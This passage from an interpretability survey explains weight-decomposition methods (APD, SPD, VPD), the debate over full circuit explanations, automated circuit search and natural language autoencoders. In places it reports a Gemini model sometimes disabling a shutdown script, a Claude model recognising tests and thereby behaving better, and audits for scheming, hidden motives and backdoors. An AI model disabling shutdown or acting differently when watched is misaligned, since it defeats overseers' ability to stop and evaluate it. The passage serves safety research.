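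Each component is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is. The decomposition of a weight matrix $W$ is

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Component $c$ measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount in the direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the components leave out. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can describe mechanisms in superposition. (The researchers call these pieces "subcomponents", because a mechanism may need several of them, but they found most of them understandable without grouping.)

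Any matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so the method adds requirements:

1. The components add up to the original weights, with $\Delta$ as small as possible.
2. Few components matter on any one token.
3. One can remove the rest in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The second requirement depends on a component's causal importance, $g_c$, which ranges from 0 to 1 and can differ at every token. A component with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 can go. A second network, which trains alongside the components, predicts these values from the model's activations. The minimality loss penalises them:

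$$L_{\text{minimality}} = \text{average over tokens of } \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

$p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.5 is penalized 76% as much as an importance of 1, so the loss is close to a count of the components in use.

Take a matrix that doubles two inputs. The first input means "French text" and the second means "computer code", and the two never occur together. Here are two ways to split the matrix into two components:

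$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On French text, the input is $(1, 0)$ and the right output is $(2, 0)$. In the first split, the first component alone produces this output, so the importances are 1 and 0 and the loss is 1. In the second split, the components produce $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Removing either one changes the output, so both have an importance of 1 and the loss is 2. The losses are the same on code, so training favours the first split, which has one component for each kind of text.

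To test the third requirement, a program multiplies each component by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

The component always stays at full strength if $g_c = 1$, but its strength can be anything from 0 to 1 if $g_c = 0$. The model's output should be nearly the same for every choice of the $r_c$.

Removing all the unimportant components at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose we add a component that writes 3 units in the "code" direction on French text, and another that writes −3. They cancel, so the total is still correct and removing both changes nothing. But removing only one changes the output, so both count as important, and the loss on French text rises from 1 to 3.

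Rank-one components can still combine two unrelated mechanisms if the mechanisms share a read or write direction. Separating them does not lower the minimality loss when they are active on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to $s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$, where $s_c$ is a component's total importance over a batch of text. Ignoring the constant factor, splitting a component that has importance 1 on 100 tokens into two that each have importance 1 on 50 tokens lowers the total penalty from 666 to 567.

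### From gradients to adversarial removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which split a network's weights into components. Each component was as large as the whole network, so it could span several layers. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then ran the network with only the highest-scoring components and trained them to reproduce the original output. It recovered, with small errors, the known mechanisms of three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons.

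The method needed too much memory for larger networks. Splitting 28 million weights into 1,000 components of this kind would require storing 28 billion numbers. The gradient estimates could also be wrong, for the same reasons as in edge attribution patching. Braun and colleagues listed sensitivity to training settings as another problem to solve.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in mid-2025, changed all three parts of the earlier method. It used rank-one components, which need 1,536 numbers for a 768-by-768 matrix instead of 589,824. It replaced the gradients with a network trained to predict each component's importance, and it partially removed components at random instead of keeping a fixed number of top-scoring ones. SPD worked on harder toy problems. Later that year, Christensen and Riggs used it to find induction heads in a toy transformer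 and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 Small.

SPD's weakness appeared in language models. Training on random removals reduces the average error, but a low average can hide some combinations of removals that cause very large errors. Suppose a model has 100 supposedly unimportant components, half of which raise a logit by 1 while the other half lower it by 1. Removing a random share of each typically changes the logit by about 3, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 50 components that lower the logit raises it by 50. In decompositions trained only on random removals, Bushnaq and colleagues found combinations that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

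Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, searches for such combinations during training. An optimiser adjusts the $r_c$ to do as much damage as possible, and the components and importances then change to reduce it:

$$L_{\text{adversarial}} = \max_{r}\ \text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{output with weights } W'(r)\big)$$

Here $W'(r)$ is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its $m_c$. VPD still uses random removals, because they stop training from stalling early and from focusing only on the worst cases. VPD also adds a penalty on frequently used components.

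Requiring a decomposition to resist this search completely would be too strict, because an unlimited search can exploit the small errors that unused circuits in superposition contribute. The researchers therefore use one set of removals for a whole batch of text in their evaluations. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance a decomposition needs.

### Results on a small language model

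The model was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the matrices that the researchers decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 components, but training used only 9,972, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token.

The table shows how well the components, without the remainder $\Delta$, reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when its loss equaled that of the components.

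| Components kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the important components left in place, the model gives the correct token about 20% less probability on a typical prediction. This is fairly good for an explanation that covers every layer, but the drop is still equivalent to undoing most of the training.

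Removing components adversarially does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after a 20-step search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, compared with about 67 when all the decomposed matrices are set to zero. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore ruin the model when removed, so the third requirement holds only against fairly weak searches. The researchers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

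### How the components compare with transcoders

At the same sparsity, VPD reproduced the model's MLPs better than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. This held for three ways of counting active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, so Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders that way.

When transcoders replace all four MLPs, each can receive either the original model's activations or activations that include errors from earlier replacements. The researchers trained separate transcoders for each setting and tested them in both. The figures are increases in loss, and those for the matched settings are the lowest the researchers report.

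| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders, trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the setting they were trained for and failed badly in the other. A faithful copy of each MLP would do about equally well in both, so these transcoders had probably learned to compensate for one another's errors. This comparison is better evidence of VPD's mechanistic faithfulness than VPD's sparsity is. We can conclude less from it about transcoders trained in the usual way.

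VPD should also avoid splitting one mechanism into many narrow ones. Suppose it represented the doubling of the French input with two components of strength 2, one for French news and one for French poetry. To keep the total at 2, $\Delta$ would have to contribute −2. Using only the news component on news would give the correct output of 2. But the poetry component would count as unimportant on news. A test could therefore switch it half on and get 3, so the split fails the third requirement.

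Allowing VPD eight times as many components hardly changed the number it used, whereas larger transcoders used more features. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features per layer, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. When smaller and larger versions of VPD were compared, the figure was 2.7%. This evidence is less convincing than the number of components used, because VPD's components match poorly between runs in general, which by itself makes multiple close matches less likely.

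Bushnaq and colleagues tested how understandable the components are by showing a language model several passages where a component was important and one where it was not, then asking the model to find the odd one out. The model did about as well as it did with features from ordinary transcoders, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention that spans several heads

Most work on attention treats each head as a unit, but the components of an attention matrix can cover all the heads in a layer. Leaving out position information, the QK matrix of head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of query and key components:

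$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c} \left(u_{Q,c}^h \cdot u_{K,c'}^h\right) v_{K,c'}^\top$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly a pair affects that head's attention. The model's second layer uses only 15 query components and 48 key components, so there are 720 pairs.

One pair of query and key components makes tokens attend to those just before them. The query component is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key component on 99.8%. The pair has this effect in several heads besides the one researchers would normally identify as the previous-token head in this layer. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query component had little effect. The heads seem to copy somewhat different information from the earlier tokens, although the evidence for this is weak.

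The same query component also works with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make the model attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. Another query component is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and works with key components for "it" and "there". This pairing lets the model detect phrases such as "there is", but it sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

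These are good examples of mechanisms that a head-by-head analysis would split up. They also explain why the model attends where it does, which the original attribution graphs for Claude could not.

### A graph for one sentence

Researchers can use components as the nodes of an attribution graph. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find which components this prediction needs, Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the importance of as many components as they could while using an adversarial search to try to spoil the prediction. This left 150 components.

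The two strongest routes to "her" are easy to follow. In the first, MLP components in the first layer respond to "princess" and various female names, and attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost". Removing one attention component on this route from the full model changed the top prediction to "his". In the second, components that respond to the verb "lost" make a pronoun more likely.

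When the researchers pruned without the adversarial search, they got a graph of only six components, which traced almost the same two routes. The difference shows up when one tests the two graphs:

| Test | 150 components | 6 components |
|---|---|---|
| All other components removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Others partly restored by an adversarial search | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The figures are the probability of "her". With everything else removed, both graphs outperform the full model, as pruned circuits in sparse models often do. The six components can produce the answer, but they cannot suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think most existing methods for finding circuits have this problem because they do not search for damaging combinations.

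The larger graph is not a full explanation either. The search still lowers its probability, and the researchers did not try to interpret all 150 components. Some may be included only because the search exploited noise, which is harder to prevent on a single prompt. To limit this, the search could adjust only the components that were already important somewhere in the prompt.

The graph for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 components and shares 95 with the first graph. Its small version also had six components, and when the researchers ran it on the princess sentence, it predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default.

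In another example, "< u , v >", the model has to close an angle bracket. One attention layer brings information about the opening bracket forward, and the next appears to use it to search for that bracket again. Removing two MLP components from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely, so the model still had the information that something needed closing but had lost the information about which symbol to use.

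The edges in these graphs come from gradients on one prompt. They estimate how strongly one component influences another, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output. The nonlinear functions in the MLPs also remain, and each neuron combines signals from many components, which could interact in complicated ways. Preliminary measurements suggest the interactions are simpler than they could be, but the researchers do not consider this definitive.

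### Changing every emoticon to a surprised face

If a component does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly active on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these components with a direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o", and the edit required no training.

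They compared this with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit but the rest of the text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components specifically for them, so other edits may be harder. The manual edit's main advantages are that it needs no labelled examples and that people can see what it changes.

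### Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour

A researcher studying one behaviour may not need all 9,972 components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in $\Delta$.

Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone would not work, because they don't constrain what a component does on other inputs. Suppose the target data for the matrix that doubles French and code contains only French, $(1, 0)$. A component with $v = (1, 5)$ and $u = (2, 0)$ gives the right output on French, $(2, 0)$. But on code, it writes $(10, 0)$, although the original matrix writes nothing in that direction.

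The targeted method therefore trains on two streams of text. On target text, an adversarial search can remove any amount of $\Delta$, so the components have to reproduce the output. On general text, $\Delta$ always stays, and the minimality loss discourages the components from being active unless the model uses them there. In a toy network with 100 mechanisms, the method found the three that the researchers asked for in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 to decompose the whole network.

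Vigouroux and Sharkey then extracted the mechanisms for CSS, a language for styling web pages, from the four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model with only these components behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language, and the model mostly repeated "the" in English. Removing individual CSS-specific components made predictions worse on CSS but didn't change them on other languages.

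Their largest model has 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 Small. It has memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 components for these two prompts. Removing the components specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and had almost no effect on other text.

The researchers also swapped the write directions of two pairs of these components, after rescaling them. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code, while most other predictions hardly changed. Training had not optimised for such a swap, and the researchers tried it only on these two pairs. This is good evidence that the components carry the association they seem to carry. However, short memorised phrases are an easy case, and Vigouroux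 and Sharkey expect removing wider knowledge to take more work.

Narrow target data can also lead the method to merge mechanisms, because it may combine components that are always active together at the same relative strength. In the four-layer model, the method found 77 components for the two import prompts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs.

### Backup mechanisms

Minimality favors decompositions that leave out duplicate mechanisms, because one of them may be enough to produce the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a toy transformer with two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone, and found that the decomposition missed many of the components involved. They also found preliminary evidence that backup mechanisms were missing from the CSS decomposition, but not from the decomposition for the import prompts.

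Self-repair causes the same difficulty for circuit discovery. The difficulty matters more if the aim is to erase dangerous knowledge, because a hidden copy could restore that knowledge. Full decompositions have the same unsolved problem, but the targeted method moves inactive mechanisms into $\Delta$, where nobody examines them.

### Cost and dependence on data

The importance network for the four-layer model had eight layers, each much wider than the model's own. Based on its published dimensions, it had about 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times as many as the matrices it helped to decompose. Training used 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, with several passes through the network at each step. The settings also need tuning, because a minimality loss that is too strong ruins the reconstruction and one that is too weak leaves too many components active.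 Targeted decomposition takes less compute, but even the largest model it has been applied to is tiny by current standards.

The components describe the model's weights, but how they are separated depends on the data used to train the decomposition. Suppose a model has a mechanism that responds only to a secret phrase, and the phrase never appears in that data. The mechanism's weights are still included in the total, but nothing in the training pushes them into a component of their own. They may end up in $\Delta$ or mixed into unrelated components. This is a disadvantage compared with the exact tensor methods for compositional networks, which can analyse weights without a dataset.

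Mechanisms that are always active are hard to separate for a related reason. In the two-component example, the right split had a lower minimality loss because French and code never occurred together. If both were present on every token, at unequal strengths, either split would need two components each time and have a loss of 2. VPD did isolate the previous-token pair, which is active almost constantly, but it might not separate several such mechanisms in the same matrix. This would be a serious limitation if the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as one that pursues a hidden goal, are active on most tokens.

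### Is there one correct set of mechanisms?

If a model has one true set of mechanisms, repeated decompositions should all find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from five random starting points and matched each component's directions with the most similar ones in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, scoring 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44 and 0.35.

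Some disagreement between runs is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two dimensions has to use at least two rank-one components, and there are many equally good ways to choose them. If this explains the disagreement, grouping the components should make the runs agree much better. Grouping helped only slightly: the similarity was 0.32 for groups and 0.28 for single components compared as whole matrices. The grouping method had not been carefully tuned, though, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

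Targeted decompositions were more consistent. For the two import prompts, two runs produced very similar read directions, but the write directions in the query and key matrices were less similar. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for each prompt separately, 69 of the 77 components from the joint run had a strong match. This consistency may not extend to a whole model, because a narrow task allows fewer alternative decompositions.

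Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition has to exist. Many sets of components may describe a network's computation equally faithfully, and if so, they would prioritize faithfulness over consistency between runs. That is reasonable for editing a model, where any set that predicts the effects of a change is enough. It is less suitable for counting a model's mechanisms or showing that a particular one is absent, because the answer could differ between runs.

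## Is a complete account of a large model's circuits a realistic goal?

Nobody has fully explained even a small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition covers every layer of a four-layer model, but it does not explain how most of the components work together. Researchers disagree about whether to keep working towards a complete account of much larger models, and two posts from late 2025 set out the main positions.

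### Full understanding or useful results

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion. One of his two main reasons is that different mechanisms can produce the same outward behaviour. A model that behaves well may share its developers' aims, or it may be scheming (hiding aims of its own). Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger.

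His second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Understanding the mechanism gives people a better chance of predicting the failure. The circuit that made it possible to predict when a sparse model would miscount brackets is a small example of this, but there is no comparable example for a safety method in a large model.

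Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress. One test replaces a feature's activations with values simulated from its written explanation and checks whether the model still performs well, and another is causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can gradually make them harder. He admits this creates poor incentives, because a circuit that passes a harder test looks no more impressive than earlier circuits.

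The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while sparse-model circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. Gao cites this difference as evidence of progress. The comparison favours the newer work, since OpenAI trained the sparse models to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this, but guesses that researchers can extend the techniques to existing models. His next target is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, from which he hopes researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

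Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue the same goal. According to a September 2025 summary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team explains its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable "proxy task" on current models, and tries the simplest methods first.

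Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that they associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

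The DeepMind team needed even less analysis for its own example, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The team gives several reasons for doubting that full reverse-engineering is within reach:

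- Features overlap, including across layers.
- Models now work over many steps and use outside tools, which makes their algorithms more complex.
- Sparse autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret.
- Models that are interpretable by design show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

But Nanda's team does not rule out success, and it calls the ambitious approach "one bet among several". In practice, it and Gao disagree about what to study and how to judge the research. Gao wants to perfect explanations of small models first. Nanda's team thinks findings in models such as GPT-2 Small may be quirks that don't generalise, and wants to judge circuit research by what it achieves on tasks.

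Both of the team's examples show that partial knowledge can be useful, but they are less reassuring about a model that deliberately hides its aims. The team says a core difficulty with steering against test awareness is verifying that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the steering. One commenter on Gao's post adds that optimising against any signal gives models an incentive to hide it, and thinks a full understanding might be harder to evade. A critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to asking for results within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that most progress is incremental.

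### Do large models have short explanations?

Some critics doubt that a complete account exists. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. A shorter explanation would have to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons rather than building up from circuits.

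The argument about length is a reason to doubt that a whole model can be summarized briefly, but few researchers expect such a summary. A large computer program can't be explained in one paragraph either, yet programmers can still understand any function in it if they know what else affects that function. The small network for modular addition also shows that a network can be much larger than a good description of what it does.

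Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite starting point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, though they were not replying to Hendrycks and Hiscott. They propose that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. This hypothesis is about networks in general, so it doesn't establish that a large model's explanation would be short enough to use.

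A commenter on Gao's post raises a harder problem than the explanation's length. Even if researchers could look up the part relevant to their question, they would need to know the whole model to be certain of the answer, because something elsewhere in it might change that answer. They could settle for a good heuristic argument, but the commenter has become less optimistic about that too after seeing how often self-repair and heads that work against the right answer complicate such arguments.

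Whether a complete account is realistic depends partly on how much the parts of a model affect one another, and the evidence so far favours the sceptics. Even in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, tens of millions of connections seemed to help with predictions, at least in the units they used. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post also suggested that every small group of inputs may have a good explanation, but that these explanations may not combine into a global one. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku would be consistent with this, since each explains one prompt.

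### The cost of human interpretation

Published estimates of researcher time vary with the kind of explanation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully labelling one graph can take one to two hours. A circuit in OpenAI's sparse models took about a day. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in which finding a group of components involved in one task took months. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

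Lindsey and colleagues reported that users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs by 2025. Labelling them all by hand would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours, or roughly four to seven years of one person's working time, and each graph would still cover only one prompt. People could not produce a complete account at this rate, even if one exists, so the ambitious position depends heavily on automation.

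### Learning to search for circuits

Programs such as ACDC and EAP-IG already find circuits automatically, but they start again for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one program to prune GPT-2 Small for many behaviours. It works as follows:

1. EAP-IG ranks the model's roughly 32,000 edges and keeps the top 3,000.
2. At each step, the program removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops.
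3. After each removal, it runs the model to see how faithful the remaining circuit is.
4. It receives a reward equal to the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

Here $k$ is the number of edges left out of $K = 3{,}000$, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $\tau$ is a target. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between small size and faithfulness. For example, if $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 20$, removing 300 edges raises the score by 0.1, but letting faithfulness fall 0.01 below the target lowers it by 0.2.

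Khadka trained the program on twelve behaviours, all variants of indirect object identification, greater-than and completing Python documentation. He then tried it on seven others without further training. The circuits it found had faithfulness scores between about 0.83 and 1.00. For the six behaviours that earlier researchers had studied in detail, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components those researchers had named. This is good evidence that the program learned something general about pruning.

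It does not yet find circuits efficiently. The table compares it with ACDC at a target faithfulness of 0.9. A pass is one run of GPT-2 Small.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: passes | MechRL: edges | MechRL: passes | MechRL: extra training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 | None |
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 | None |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 | About 40,000 |
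| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 | About 40,000 |

The original training took about another 600,000 passes. ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes per behaviour across the ten in the full comparison, so MechRL would have to find circuits for about 100 new behaviours, without extra training, to save any computation. Those circuits would also usually be larger than ACDC's. Khadka had to leave out induction because its circuit in GPT-2 Small is spread over too many edges. Like ACDC, MechRL automates only the search for circuits.

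### Letting AI explain the parts

Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to label attribution graphs automatically. It describes each feature from examples of text that activate it, then groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 graphs for questions like the one about the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the features in those groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

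On 15 graphs that people had already labelled, another language model could match features to the automatic groups at least as well as to the human ones. This tests whether the labels fit, not whether the graph describes the computation correctly. The method does not account for where each feature occurs or how features affect one another, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to reveal the known mechanism. Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model pick the ten most promising, two of which they found interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

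AI agents can also run experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits with known functions. The agents observed each component's activity, proposed a role for it, wrote code for an ablation or patching experiment, and revised the proposal if the experiment contradicted it. They also tried to explain a ten-component circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers.

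| Model behind the agent | Right type of role | Right description of the task | Code that ran | Correct roles in Llama (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common would have been right 44% of the time. The circuits also had only about two components on average. Gemini's results are the most worrying, because it described the small circuits best but mostly failed on the real one. It tended to treat any signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

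The agents were usually good at proposing explanations that fitted their observations, but worse at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the circuits without prescribing a procedure, and it ran a causal experiment on only 15. Many of the failures were ordinary programming errors, which newer models may well avoid. Poorly chosen experiments could be harder to notice, because the resulting explanation may still sound right.

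Checking the agents against published circuits is also unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six circuits. The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published answers. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well. In other cases the human answer was doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of 150 new examples.

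Automation has therefore done much more to make labels easy to produce than to make explanations trustworthy. A complete account would also mean something different if AI systems wrote and checked most of it, because people would understand the parts they looked up and have to trust the AI for the rest.

### Asking a model what its activations mean

Laboratories that need an answer about a model today can use tools that don't require circuit analysis. An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended earlier, narrower versions to questions of any kind. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and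 answer from that text.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbaliser, $\mathrm{AV}$, turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor, $\mathrm{AR}$, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average error

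$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\,\big\|^2$$

The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The text could in principle become a code that only the two copies can decode, so the researchers first train the copies on readable summaries.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The autoencoders' explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user was not a native English speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations also indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

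In another experiment, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without access to the training data, the auditor failed in most attempts, but the explanations raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%.

The explanations sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

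Even an accurate explanation describes what an activation contains at one point, without showing how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6 and again found a plan to end the line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Steering with this vector changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the plan affects the output, but not how the model chose the word or built the rest of the line around it. They also warn that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, even where mechanistic methods can detect it.
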